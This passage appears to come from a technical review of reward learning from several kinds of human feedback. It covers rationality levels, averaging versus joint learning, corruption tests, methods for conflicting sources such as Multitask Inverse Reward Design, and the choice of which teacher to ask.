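P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r) × … × P(cₙ | r).

Each factor has its own options, grounding function and β. For Alice's soup, multiplying the three factors gives an 84% probability that her ideal is 3, which is the true value, and reduces the probability that it is 4 to 11%. The comparison offset the bias in the correction because choosing between two soups took no effort.

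Jeon and colleagues state that the formula requires conditional independence. That condition fails if Alice eats with friends who admire anyone who can handle hot food, because she might compare, correct and stop as if her ideal were 5. The learner would then infer that her ideal is 5, and more evidence from meals with the same friends would only make it more certain.

The formula also puts the same *r* in every factor, so it assumes that all the feedback expresses one set of values. But Alice might correct her soup according to taste and compare soups according to what is good for her stomach. No single ideal level would then describe both kinds of feedback. The learner would still produce one, and it would depend partly on the rationality levels the learner assumed.

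When people can choose what kind of feedback to give, their choice is also evidence, which Jeon and colleagues call a meta-choice. If Alice could have corrected the soup but instead told the cook to stop, the learner can infer that stopping suited her better. But she may have said "stop" only because it was quicker, and a learner without a term for effort would mistake her choice for evidence about her taste.

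### A rationality level for each kind of feedback

The rationality level the learner assumes also determines how much a mistake misleads it. Suppose toast is worth 2 more than cake to Alice, and she takes cake once by mistake. If the learner assumes β is 1, her choice multiplies the odds that cake is instead worth 2 more to her than toast by e², or about 7. If it assumes β is 5, her choice multiplies those odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

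Many earlier studies set β to 1 or another fixed number for every kind of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimated β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and stops. They asked for feedback about known reward functions, found the β that best explained the answers, and then used it to infer an unknown reward function. In simulated grids, this worked much better than a fixed value when the simulated people were unreliable, and nearly as well as knowing the true β. Overestimating β was worse than underestimating it, so they recommend a low value when no good estimate is available.

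That advice is less straightforward when a learner has several sources, because too low a value for one source makes the others count for too much. In one simulation, the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request next, and the true levels were 10 for comparisons, 1 for stops and 0.1 for demonstrations. A learner that assumed a level of 1 for all three requested the wrong feedback, because that level was too low for comparisons and too high for demonstrations. The right levels were particularly important for choosing what to request.

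Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with biases. Some undervalued later rewards, some attended mainly to the most intense moments, and others were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Estimating β improved the results for the first two biases but not for optimism. Even for those two, a learner given the exact bias often did much better. At some strengths of bias, many different reward functions fit the behavior about equally well. The noisily rational model could match an extremely short-sighted person's behavior almost perfectly and still recover the reward less accurately than a learner that modeled the short-sightedness.

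We would expect this from a method that treats bias as extra noise. A low β makes the learner give less weight to a biased source, but doesn't show the direction of the bias. The lower weight can still help if the other sources don't share that bias.

The researchers tested the method on seven people, each of whom gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately slippery, so people often failed to show what they intended. For each reward function, the researchers estimated β from the other four. Using this estimate improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference to learning from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the learner could choose between the two kinds of feedback. The study is small, but it uses both kinds of feedback from the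 same real people. Because the slippery controls affected only the demonstrations, it is a favorable case for adding comparisons.

### Averaging separate reward functions

A simpler way to combine sources is to learn one reward function from each and average them. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tried this with six kinds of simulated feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. A description gives one score to a group of similar situations. They tested the method in ten environments, including simulated bodies that learn to run or swim, a robot arm and highway traffic.

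No single kind of feedback was best on every task. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally did well, but demonstrations were best for the swimming task. The averaged reward function matched the best single kind of feedback for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running figure, but performed at or below the average of the six kinds for Walker2d, a walking figure. The researchers also tried giving more weight to reward functions with more certain estimates, but thought their measures of certainty might be poor.

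One difficulty with averaging is that reward functions have no natural scale. Suppose comparisons produce a reward function that gives 5 to toast and 3 to cake, while ratings produce one that gives 30 to toast and 50 to cake. The average favors cake, 26.5 to 17.5. Dividing the second function by ten leaves its preferences unchanged but makes the average a tie.

The corrections and demonstrations in the experiment could also share errors, because Metz and colleagues generated both from the same trained expert programs. For a correction, an expert started from the same point as an imperfect segment of behavior, and the researchers kept its version only if it scored higher. They reused these improved segments as demonstrations. If the experts had learned an odd way of running, both kinds of feedback would have favored it, and their agreement would not have been independent evidence that the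 gait was valuable.

The reward functions learned from corrections and demonstrations also resembled the true one less than the others did. Metz and colleagues attribute this to the experts, since the other four kinds of feedback came directly from the true reward. They didn't test whether the shared origin made averaging worse, so it may not explain the failure on Walker2d.

Performance was a poor guide to whether the learner had found the true reward. A simulated humanoid trained on demonstrations came close to expert performance even though its learned reward function had a low correlation with the true one. For Ant, a four-legged figure, the correlation was high but the performance was disappointing.

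### Learning from all the feedback at once

Baur and colleagues train one neural network on all the feedback together instead of averaging. For each situation, the network estimates a reward and how uncertain that estimate is. Training adjusts the estimates to make the recorded comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops as likely as possible while keeping the estimates close to a simple initial guess. Nobody has to convert the feedback to a common form or choose how much each kind should count.

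Comparisons use the noisily rational formula. A demonstration is a series of such choices, one for each step:

P(demonstration | R) = Π [ exp( β × Q(s, a) ) ÷ Σ exp( β × Q(s, b) ) ].

Here *s* is the situation at each step, *a* is the action the person took, and the sum covers every available action *b*. Q(s, a) is the total reward someone would get by taking *a* and then acting perfectly.

For ratings, the model divides the scale of total reward with cutpoints, ψ. The probability of a rating of *k* for behavior with total reward *R* is

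P(k | R) = F(ψₖ − R) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − R),

where F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The gaps between cutpoints can differ, so moving from "bad" to "neutral" may take a larger improvement than moving from "neutral" to "good".

The model for stops assumes that a supervisor loses patience as mistakes accumulate. If Δₜ is the reward lost by acting imperfectly at step *t*, the chance of a stop at that step, given that none has happened yet, is

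hₜ = 1 − exp( −λ × (Δₜ + ρΔₜ₋₁ + ρ²Δₜ₋₂ + …) ).

The supervisor is stricter when λ is larger and forgets earlier mistakes sooner when ρ is smaller. The first stop comes at step *t* with probability (1 − h₁) × … × (1 − hₜ₋₁) × hₜ.

Jeon and colleagues assume that Alice stops the cook because she would rather have a soup of 4 than the soup of 7 she would otherwise get, whereas the model used by Baur and colleagues assumes that she does so because the chili already in the soup was a mistake. People stop things for both reasons, and a learner that assumes the wrong one may reach the wrong conclusion about what they value.

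The researchers compared the joint method with averaging. In the table, random behavior scores 0 and a program trained on the true reward scores 100. A score can exceed 100 because that program wasn't perfect.

| Task | Best single kind of feedback | Averaging | Joint learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84.1 (stops) | 54.9 | 100.0 |
| Grid with few rewards | 95.0 (demonstrations) | 94.1 | 100.0 |
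| Grid with a trap | 78.3 (comparisons) | 47.3 | 95.3 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 59.9 | 93.5 |

Joint learning beat averaging on all four tasks. It also beat the best single source on the grids, but there it had far more evidence: 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration. The researchers therefore ran another test with the same total amount of feedback for every method. With 64 pieces of feedback, the mixture of all four kinds scored 53 on the grid with few rewards and 46 on the grid with a trap, while comparisons alone scored 70 and 75. On the grid with a cliff, the full mixture scored about the same as the best single source, but one pair of sources scored 99. Combining sources can add information, but dividing a small amount of feedback among all of them can work worse than using only one or two good ones.

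### The corruption test

Baur and colleagues then corrupted the feedback without telling the learner. They made comparisons and demonstrations almost random while the learner still assumed that they were highly reliable. They added noise to the ratings, and made the simulated supervisor much more lenient about stopping than the learner assumed. This table shows how much of its original score the joint learner kept on each grid:

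| Corrupted feedback | Cliff | Few rewards | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 90% | 90% | 96% |
| Ratings | 100% | 100% | 105% |
| Stops | 100% | 90% | 105% |
| Demonstrations | 38% | 50% | 77% |
| All four | 43% | 50% | 56% |

The joint learner kept at least 90% of its performance when comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted. Learners that relied on a single kind of feedback usually lost much more when it was corrupted, and in the worst case kept only 10%. But on the first two grids, corrupting the demonstrations alone hurt the joint learner about as much as corrupting everything. These are averages of ten runs with wide margins of error, so a difference like 38% versus 43% means little.

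The assumed rationality level may explain why the demonstrations did so much damage. Their true β was 0.1, but the learner assumed 10, so it treated an almost aimless walk across the grid as a series of deliberate choices. Ghosal and colleagues warn about this kind of overestimate. The overestimate was even larger for the comparisons (a true β of 0.01 and an assumed β of 5), but nearly random comparisons contradict one another, while a single demonstration has no others to contradict it. If this explanation is right, several demonstrations or a lower assumed β would make the joint learner less fragile, but the test didn't vary either.

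### Which feedback narrows the reward most

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied which kind of feedback would reveal the most about a person's reward function if that person made no errors. They measured this by the range of reward functions that remained consistent with the feedback. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the color of each square on a grid.

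With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the range most. If Alice makes her own soup with a spiciness of 3, the learner finds out that 3 is at least as good as every other level, whereas a comparison covers only two levels. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed the range most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. Comparisons can rank every pair of soups, but however often Alice makes her ideal soup, the learner won't find out whether she prefers a 0 or a 10. Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons leave a strictly smaller range than unlimited feedback of any of the other three kinds.

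Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are more informative than comparisons when people are highly reliable, but less informative when they aren't, even if β is the same for both. A person giving a demonstration has many possible actions to choose from, and an unreliable person will often pick one that reveals little. A learner can design a comparison so that either answer is useful. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, the best plan was to begin with demonstrations and switch to comparisons once the learner knew roughly what the person wanted. That plan makes sense for a skilled demonstrator, but the first few demonstrations from an unskilled one may reveal little.

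Even unlimited, error-free feedback of every kind may not determine the reward function if it all comes from one environment. If every spicy soup at Alice's café also contains meat, nothing she does there can show which of the two she dislikes. Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this and propose choosing environments that separate the possible explanations. In their tests on new grids, choosing environments this way led to little or no loss of reward, while spreading the same amount of feedback at random did worse. Their method needs a teacher who already knows the true reward function, so the results show how efficiently a known goal could be taught but don't show how to discover an unknown one.

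A person can sometimes show which explanation for a correction is right by changing the environment. Suppose someone pushes a robot arm away from a laptop. The push also moves the arm away from a nearby cup and lengthens its path, so the reason for it is unclear. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose keeping the robot's motion the same and moving the laptop instead. When the laptop and cup were side by side, none of their four models learned from pushes that the laptop was what mattered. When the researchers moved the laptop instead, one model learned roughly the right area to avoid, and two others learned too wide an area. The researchers produced this feedback themselves and plan to study how other people would use the method.

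### Simulated errors and human biases

Of these experiments, the corruption test comes closest to testing triangulation, but most of the errors in it were noise. Only the lenient supervisor resembled a bias, and it affected just one source. The simulated sources' errors were also independent by design.

Suppose Alice prefers toast to cake, and a learner has 20 observations from each of three sources. The learner assumes that each observation has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others. A source that works as expected points to toast 16 times and to cake 4 times. Each observation for toast multiplies the odds for toast by 4, and each observation for cake divides them by 4, so this source multiplies the odds by 4¹², or about 17 million. A biased source that points to cake 16 times and to toast 4 times divides the odds by the same amount.

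| What goes wrong | Learner's conclusion |
|---|---|
| One source becomes random | Toast, by 4²⁴ to 1 |
| One source has a bias toward cake | Toast, by 4¹² to 1 |
| Two sources share a bias toward cake | Cake, by 4¹² to 1 |

Random answers cancel out, so the first case does little harm. In the other two cases, the learner receives the same pattern of feedback, with two sources agreeing and the third contradicting them. It is therefore equally confident in both cases, although it is right in only one. A method could pass every part of the corruption test and still fail in the last case. Baur and colleagues say they have yet to apply their method to real people, whose feedback may contain systematic biases.

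Studies with people cover only parts of this problem. When Kharyal and colleagues replaced simulated ratings with ratings from eight people, their robots performed only slightly worse, even though people often gave different ratings to behavior that earned similar rewards. This suggests that noise in a single source may do little harm. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared segments of robot behavior. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the segment with the lower true reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect. A simulated person who follows the true reward would not make this error, which could easily affect ratings and corrections too. The screen also displayed each segment's true reward as a tiebreaker, which probably made the volunteers' answers more accurate.

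Other studies collected more than one kind of feedback. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people's ratings and rankings disagreed for some pairs of chatbot responses. In one case, the people ranking the responses favored one for its density and found the other dull. The researchers assigned three annotators to each rating or ranking, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between people rather than between methods.

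*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) tested a learner that combined demonstrations with corrections 12 participants gave a robot in their own words. The learner had learned each user's reward by the end of the sequence, while competing methods got worse as they picked up irrelevant features. But experts supplied the demonstrations, so a bias in one participant's thinking could not have affected both the corrections and the demonstrations.

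In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), Mehta and Losey had each participant teach a real robot arm with two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. This comes closer to the study needed to find out whether a person who errs in a demonstration makes the same error in a comparison, but they used it instead to compare their learning method with three others.

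There is reason to expect shared biases even among many people. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) is about the condition raters are in when they compare AI responses. It argues that raters who work under similar conditions may lean the same way on certain kinds of question, and that a reward function trained on their answers will probably absorb the lean. For example, if the raters' condition raises the share who prefer one response from 50% to 56%, a model that fits the data exactly will raise its reward, relative to the other response, by

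log(0.56 ÷ 0.44) − log(0.50 ÷ 0.50) ≈ 0.24.

This bias is small for one pair, but it favors the same type of response every time the question comes up. If the same raters also gave ratings or corrections during the same shift, those could have the same bias.

To measure such biases, researchers need to know the right answers. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests comparing people's feedback with examples that have known rewards, then using the measured bias to interpret new feedback. Researchers could extend this to several sources by giving participants a known goal and a map with one square mislabeled. They could then collect demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops from each person, and check whether a joint learner becomes confident in the wrong reward function. This would measure the effect of a false belief that all the sources share.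 It would show less about the effects of temptation or the wish to look good, because people working toward an assigned goal have little reason to act on either.

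## What to do when sources conflict

Suppose Alice praises toast but eats cake. Before combining these two pieces of evidence, an observer should try to find out why they conflict, because a method that works well if she made a mistake can work badly if she changed her mind.

### Four reasons for a conflict

| Reason | How it might apply to Alice | A check | What to do if it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
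| One source is wrong | She praises toast to impress her friends | Ask her again in private | Correct that source or give it less weight |
| The contexts differ | She eats cake on workdays, but talks about her weekends | Compare her words and choices for the same day | Learn a preference for each context |
| She has changed | She ate most of the cake before a warning from her doctor | Put the evidence in date order | Rely on the recent evidence |
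| She holds two values | She cares about both pleasure and health | Point out the conflict and see whether she gives up either | Keep both and learn how she trades them off |

People hardly notice when their preferences depend on context, so these differences are easy to miss. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong mentions preferring cereal to curry most mornings and curry to cereal at lunch, which nobody considers irrational. A learner whose records left out the time of day would see a contradiction. Changes over time are hard to handle because some sources go back further than others. If an observer has ten years of Alice's lunches and two weeks of her conversations, the lunches will dominate any calculation that counts observations, even if she gave up cake last month.

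These checks can make one explanation more likely, but some conflicts remain ambiguous even when the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong shows this with three versions of the anchoring experiment.

In the standard version, a random number shifts what people offer, as with the bids for chocolate. In another version, the vendor first compliments or insults each person. Armstrong predicts that people would pay more after a compliment. The last version is the same, except that the vendor tells people the whole exchange, including their decision, will be broadcast to the world.

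Suppose that in all three versions, Alice bids $6 for a cake in one condition and $4 in the other. Armstrong judges the gap to be a bias when a random number causes it, perfectly rational when a public insult does, and somewhere in between when the insult is private. An observer who accepts these judgments should treat the random-number bids as two distorted readings of one price, so averaging them to $5 would be reasonable. When the insult is public, both bids are accurate. Alice values the cake at $6, but she would lose dignity worth $2 to her by buying it from someone who has just humiliated her, so averaging the bids would be wrong.

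The bids alone don't distinguish these cases. According to Armstrong, people distinguish them using a theory of what shouldn't matter, based on the stories they tell about themselves. In these stories, people include a few complex emotions, such as shame and joy, and dismiss small isolated preferences as quirks. An insult can be part of such a story, unlike a random number. Armstrong admits that the stories are inconsistent and that other people and cultures would apply them differently. For example, someone who prides herself on ignoring rude vendors might call her $4 bid a lapse.

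### Why multiplying likelihoods fails

Suppose one source puts the value of a dish to Alice at 0 and another puts it at 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the observer treats both errors as normally distributed and independent, multiplying the likelihoods gives

estimate = (0 + 10) ÷ 2 = 5, with a standard deviation of √(1 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.7.

The observer is now confident in a value five standard deviations from what either source reported. Because the normal curve falls so steeply, two errors of 5 are far more likely than one error of 10, and the calculation makes 5 about 72 billion times as likely as 0 or 10. But if both observation models were right, a gap this large would occur about once in 650 billion cases, so at least one model is almost certainly wrong.

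The calculation doesn't reflect this, because the final uncertainty depends only on the uncertainties of the inputs and not on how far apart they are (Trassinelli and Maxton, 2024, *A minimalistic and general weighted averaging method for inconsistent data*). The standard deviation would still be 0.7 if both sources had reported 5. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the same failure for reward functions. When two sources conflict, every possible reward function makes at least one of them very unlikely, and rescaling these tiny probabilities to add up to one is likely to produce a meaningless result.

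### Remedies

Several remedies are available for this conflict, and they lead to very different beliefs.

| Remedy | Belief about the value | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the likelihoods | 5 ± 0.7 | Both observation models are right |
| Give the source reporting 0 four times the weight | 2 ± 0.9 | Both sources are merely noisy, one more than the other |
| Widen the uncertainty | 5 ± 5 | Nobody knows what went wrong |
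| Allow that a source may be broken | 47% near 0, 47% near 10, 5% anywhere | One source is probably wrong, but nobody knows which |
| Defer to the source reporting 0 | 0 ± 1 | There is independent reason to trust that source |
| Ask Alice | Depends on her answer | A question costs less than a mistake |

Giving one source less weight moves the compromise but doesn't make it more believable. The observer can cut the weight of the source reporting 10 to a quarter of what it was by doubling its standard deviation to 2. The estimate then becomes 2, which is still four of these larger standard deviations from 10.

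Physicists often widen the uncertainty when measurements disagree. They multiply it by the Birge ratio, which compares the actual spread of *n* measurements with the spread their stated errors would predict:

Birge ratio = √( χ² ÷ (n − 1) ),

where χ² adds up the squared distance of each measurement from the average, in units of its own standard deviation. Here χ² is 25 + 25 = 50, so the ratio is about 7 and the standard deviation grows from 0.7 to 5. *Averaging Results with Theoretical Uncertainties* (2008) recommends the same adjustment for two measurements when there is no good way to find out where the fault lies.

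The adjustment increases the uncertainty but leaves the estimate at 5, which can be a serious defect. Trassinelli and Maxton simulated measurements of a quantity whose true value was 1, then added one outlier at 1.5 with a very small stated error. The standard average was 1.166 ± 0.019. Applying the Birge ratio increased the uncertainty to 0.054 but didn't change the average, which was still about three standard deviations too high.

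Treating each stated error as the smallest the real error could be gave better results. One version of this method, by Sivia and Skilling, gave 1.019 ± 0.037. It assigns a much higher probability to large errors, so a single bad measurement shifts the average less. For the sources reporting 0 and 10, it makes each of those values about three times as likely as 5.

An observer can also model failure explicitly. If each source has a 10% chance of being broken, a broken source reports a random number between −5 and 15, and the true value was equally likely to be anywhere in that range before the reports came in, then there is a 47% chance that only the source reporting 0 works, a 47% chance that only the other does, and a 5% chance that both are broken. A compromise between the two reports is now very unlikely to be right. But the result is very sensitive to the failure rates. If the source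 reporting 10 fails only 1% of the time, the odds are 11 to one in its favor. Nobody has measured such rates for evidence about values, and the calculation also assumes that the sources fail independently.

Deferring to one source is easy but hard to justify. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (Gagnon, 2021) studies how to make prior opinion give way to data when the two conflict. The usual method gives the prior "heavy tails", so that it doesn't rule out distant values too firmly. Gagnon finds that with the common choice, a Student distribution, the rejected opinion keeps some influence, while a distribution with heavier tails removes that influence completely if the opinion is far from the data. If the opinion is closer but much too confident, even those tails fail, and Gagnon proposes tails that don't decline at all. Alice's sources are overconfident in this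 way, since nine cakes in ten lunches were enough for odds of 43 million to one. However, Gagnon assumes that the data can be trusted, and an observer with only Alice's words and lunches has to decide which of them to treat as the trusted data.

All these remedies assume that there is one value to find. If Alice cares about both pleasure and health, she may want a compromise. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that adding reward functions can be justified when each one is correct, because John Harsanyi's work on combining different people's interests suggests that maximizing a weighted sum leaves no way to do better on one without doing worse on another. Adding them is misleading when one of the reward functions is a mistake.

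### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Krasheninnikov and colleagues proposed a method for cases in which two learners have each produced a reward function and at least one is wrong. They aim for a broad belief about the reward, without trying to work out which function is wrong, so that an agent such as a household robot can act while it learns more. The agent can't wait until it is certain, because people don't want a robot that has to learn how they like their walls painted before it will bake a cake. So it has to earn some reward now, ask useful questions, and avoid actions that would prevent it from doing what the person turns out to want.

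They represent each reward function as a list of weights on features, such as the number of cakes and toasts, and identify four desirable properties for the combined belief:

- **Mixed weights.** It should include every reward function that takes each weight from one input or the other, in case separate errors have affected different weights.
- **Intermediate trade-offs.** If the inputs disagree about how much one feature is worth relative to another, it should include all the rates of exchange between them.
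- **Informativeness.** If both inputs lead to the same behavior, most of the reward functions in the belief should too. In the strong version, this applies to each feature separately, so if both inputs would produce one cake, every reward function in the belief should produce one cake.
- **Balance.** The behavior that each input recommends should be about equally likely, even if one input uses larger numbers.

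Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), has four steps:

1. Draw a random number *b* between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of behaviors. Each has a probability *b* of coming from an agent that pursues one input reward function, and otherwise comes from an agent that pursues the other.
3. Find a single reward function that would lead a noisily rational agent to produce the same average amount of each feature as the whole set.
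4. Repeat with new values of *b*. The reward functions found in this way make up the belief.

The method thus averages behavior instead of weights. If F(θ) is the average amount of each feature that results from pursuing reward function θ, every θ in the belief satisfies

F(θ) = α F(θ₁) + (1 − α) F(θ₂), for some α between 0 and 1.

The true reward is also a weighted sum of the features, so pursuing θ must earn a true reward between those earned by pursuing θ₁ and θ₂. If following Alice's words would earn 60 and following her choices would earn 40, pursuing any reward function in the belief would earn between 40 and 60. Averaging the weights doesn't guarantee this. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe a case in which both inputs lead to options that share a feature, but their average leads to an option that lacks it.

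MIRD guarantees only as much reward as the worse input would earn. If a false belief has corrupted both Alice's words and her choices, so that each would earn 5, MIRD guarantees no more than 5. The guarantee also applies only in the environment where the method simulated the behaviors, because reward functions that led to the same behavior there may lead to different behavior when new options are available.

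The researchers also tested a variant, MIRD-IF, which simulates agents pursuing all the mixed-weight reward functions as well as the two inputs. They compared both methods with five simpler ones:

| Method | Mixed weights | Intermediate trade-offs | Strong informativeness | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the inputs | No | No | No | No |
| Multiply normal likelihoods | Yes | Yes | No | No |
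| Weighted averages of the inputs | No | No | No | Roughly |
| All mixed-weight reward functions, equally likely | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Weighted averages of the mixed-weight reward functions | Yes | Yes | No | Roughly |
| MIRD | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

No method has all four properties.

### The cooking tests

Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran their tests in a small simulated kitchen. The agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into either cake or avocado toast. It cannot undo any of these steps. To evaluate an action, the agent calculates how much the action would reduce the reward it could still earn under each reward function in its belief, then subtracts the average reduction from the action's expected value.

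In the most revealing test, an agent had to decide how to use its flour. One input gave 3 points for cake and none for toast, the other gave 3 for toast and none for cake, and both gave 1 for pasta.

If separate errors may have affected the weights, both 3s could be wrong. Alice might then want neither cake nor toast, and pasta would be best, so the agent should keep the flour, as it did under MIRD-IF and the other methods that include mixed weights. But if the observer trusts the inputs where they lead to the same behavior, it should rule out pasta, because neither input would lead an agent to make it. The agent should then make dough, as it did under MIRD, because dough is useful for both cake and toast.

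So the same inputs required opposite behavior, depending on which property the researchers wanted. The disagreement is about how much weight to give agreement between two sources. If the sources have unrelated errors, their agreement against pasta is good evidence. If Alice's words and choices both reflect a mistaken belief that the pasta contains egg, that agreement is weak evidence, and keeping the flour is wiser.

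Another test shows that a belief can also be too broad. Both inputs gave cake a positive weight, 1 in one and about 0.1 in the other, so the agent should have baked one. Multiplying normal likelihoods gave an average weight of 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.71, which leaves a 22% chance that Alice dislikes cake. Because of that chance, the agent did not bake a cake, though it did with each of the other six methods.

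The researchers tested balance by giving toast a weight of 1 in one input and cake a weight between 0.01 and 0.7 in the other. The agent should have made dough and then stopped. Adding the inputs always produced toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to let toast override cake. However, they sometimes did nothing, because their fitted reward functions could give dough a negative weight.

These experiments are proofs of concept in a kitchen environment with one agent and three possible dishes. MIRD requires a model of how the environment works and has to solve a learning problem for every reward function it draws, which would take a lot of computation in a realistic setting. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggested ways to scale it up, and left for later work the question of how well the resulting belief helps in choosing what to ask.

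### Later work on conflicting sources

Later research has mostly taken other approaches. Baur and colleagues still multiply together one likelihood for each kind of feedback, which works well if the models of the feedback are right. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) gives each source its own distorted reward function and limits how far that source's answers may depart in total from the ideal ones. That suits sources whose errors fade, because a lasting bias like Alice's adds to the total with every comparison.

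Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, let the learner decide how to treat each source. Their method learns one reward function *R* from several experts' comparisons, together with a trust value α for each expert:

P(expert prefers i to j) = 1 ÷ ( 1 + exp( −α × (R(i) − R(j)) ) ).

The learner accepts an expert's answers when α is positive, ignores them when α is near zero, and reverses them when α is negative. An expert who is always wrong is therefore as useful as one who is always right. The sign flip is a problem again, however, because reversing the signs of *R* and every α leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues deal with this by starting with equal trust in every expert and zero reward for everything, so the majority sets the initial direction.

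The method found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable simulated experts and one reversed expert, who tended to prefer the worse option, but it never did with one reliable expert and three reversed ones. In tests with ten experts, it succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones, but was close to chance when their numbers were equal. A conflict between what Alice says and what she chooses for lunch would also be a tie. A single trust value for her choices also fits badly, because temptation affects her choice of desserts more than her choice of soups. When Hosseini and colleagues simulated an expert who gave reversed answers only some of the time, the method reduced its trust in that expert instead of reversing the answers. It would probably also reduce its trust in all of Alice's choices, and so lose good evidence about soup.

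### A choice of flights

Krasheninnikov and colleagues use another example to explain why intermediate trade-offs are useful. An assistant has to book a flight for Alice, who said she wants the shortest flight but has usually taken cheap ones. Her words lead to a reward function that subtracts 1 point for each dollar and 9 for each hour, while her choices lead to one that subtracts 9 for each dollar and 1 for each hour. The table gives the total points subtracted for each flight under both reward functions and under their average, so lower numbers are better.

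| Flight | Her words (1, 9) | Her choices (9, 1) | Average (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | 82 | **18** | 50 |
| $2, 5 hours | 47 | 23 | **35** |
| $6, 2 hours | 24 | 56 | 40 |
| $9, 1 hour | **18** | 82 | 50 |

Averaging the weights selects the $2 flight, which neither source favors. This may be a sensible compromise, but the average doesn't show how doubtful it is. Suppose the assistant instead considers every weight on dollars from 1 to 9 equally likely, with the two weights always adding up to 10. The $9 flight is best if the weight on dollars is below 2.5 (an 18.8% chance), the $6 flight from there to about 4.3 (22.3%), the $2 flight from there to 8 (46.4%), and the $1 flight above 8 (12.5%). The $2 flight is the most likely to be best, but Alice would probably prefer one of the other three.

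This gives the assistant a reason to ask. If it books the $2 flight without asking, the expected cost is 35. If it knew her exact weights, the expected cost would fall to 29.4. A single well-chosen question can achieve most of that reduction. Asking whether she prefers the $2 flight or the $6 flight lowers the expected cost to 30.3. Asking about the $1 and $2 flights lowers it only to 34.7, because she would very probably choose the $2 flight.

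Methods that treat feedback as free of error can't represent Alice's situation. In the framework of Larian and colleagues, for example, feedback rules out every reward function that contradicts it. If the assistant took Alice's words as a firm choice of the $9 flight and her past behavior as a firm choice of the $1 flight, the weight on dollars would have to be both below 2.5 and above 8, so no reward function would remain.

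MIRD has a different problem here because it reproduces mixtures of the behaviors that the inputs recommend. A typical reward function in its belief would lead the assistant to book sometimes the $1 flight and sometimes the $9 flight. If Alice's true weights are 5 and 5, both flights have a penalty of 50. The guarantee holds, since this is no worse than following either source, but the assistant misses the $2 flight, which has a penalty of 35. To imitate an even mixture of the two extremes, the fitted reward function would even have to favor flights for being long and expensive. For choices like this one, MIRD-IF or a direct spread over the weights is a better basis for deciding what to ask.

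### Whom to ask, and what

These figures assume that Alice answers accurately. But her answer is another statement, and if she asked for the shortest flight because she likes to seem busy, the same motive may distort her answer. To resolve a conflict, an observer should look for a source whose likely errors differ from those of the conflicting sources, such as the choice Alice makes between the $2 and $6 flights when she spends her own money.

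Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that the teacher who makes the fewest mistakes is often not the best one to ask. A perfectly rational teacher always picks the better of two options, so its answers don't show how much better that option is. A noisily rational teacher makes more mistakes when the gap between the options is small, so its mistakes help to show how large the gap is. For example, a teacher with a rationality level of 1 picks the better option 73% of the time if it is better by 1, and 95% of the time if it is better by 3.

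Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 teachers with different rationality levels who compared pairs of restaurants. For each question, their algorithm chose the teacher whose answer would improve its estimate most. This worked better than always asking the most rational teacher or picking one at random. On average, the algorithm began with highly rational teachers to learn which features were good or bad, then moved to noisier teachers to learn how good or bad each feature was.

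How much more a person values one thing than another can change a decision even when the ranking stays the same. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that recommends conferences to a student and can ask professors which kinds of paper are more relevant. At the first conference, 80% of the papers are about applications and the rest are theory. At the second, 20% are about applications and the rest are benchmarks. If applications are worth 8 to the student, benchmarks 5 and theory 1, the first conference is better, with an average value of 6.6 per paper against 5.6. If applications are worth only 6, the second is better, with 5.2 against 5.0. A professor who never errs would rank applications above benchmarks in both cases.

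Freedman and colleagues say that it can be better to ask a noisy professor. Moderate noise is useful because how often the professor favors an option shows how much more it is worth, without hiding which option is worth more. But the professor in their example has a rationality level of 0.01, which is too noisy to help much. This professor would favor applications over benchmarks 50.75% of the time if applications are worth 8 and 50.25% if they are worth 6. It would take about 10,000 answers for that difference to equal one standard error. A professor with a rationality level of 1 would favor applications 95% or 73% of the time, and a couple of dozen answers would usually be enough to tell the two values apart.

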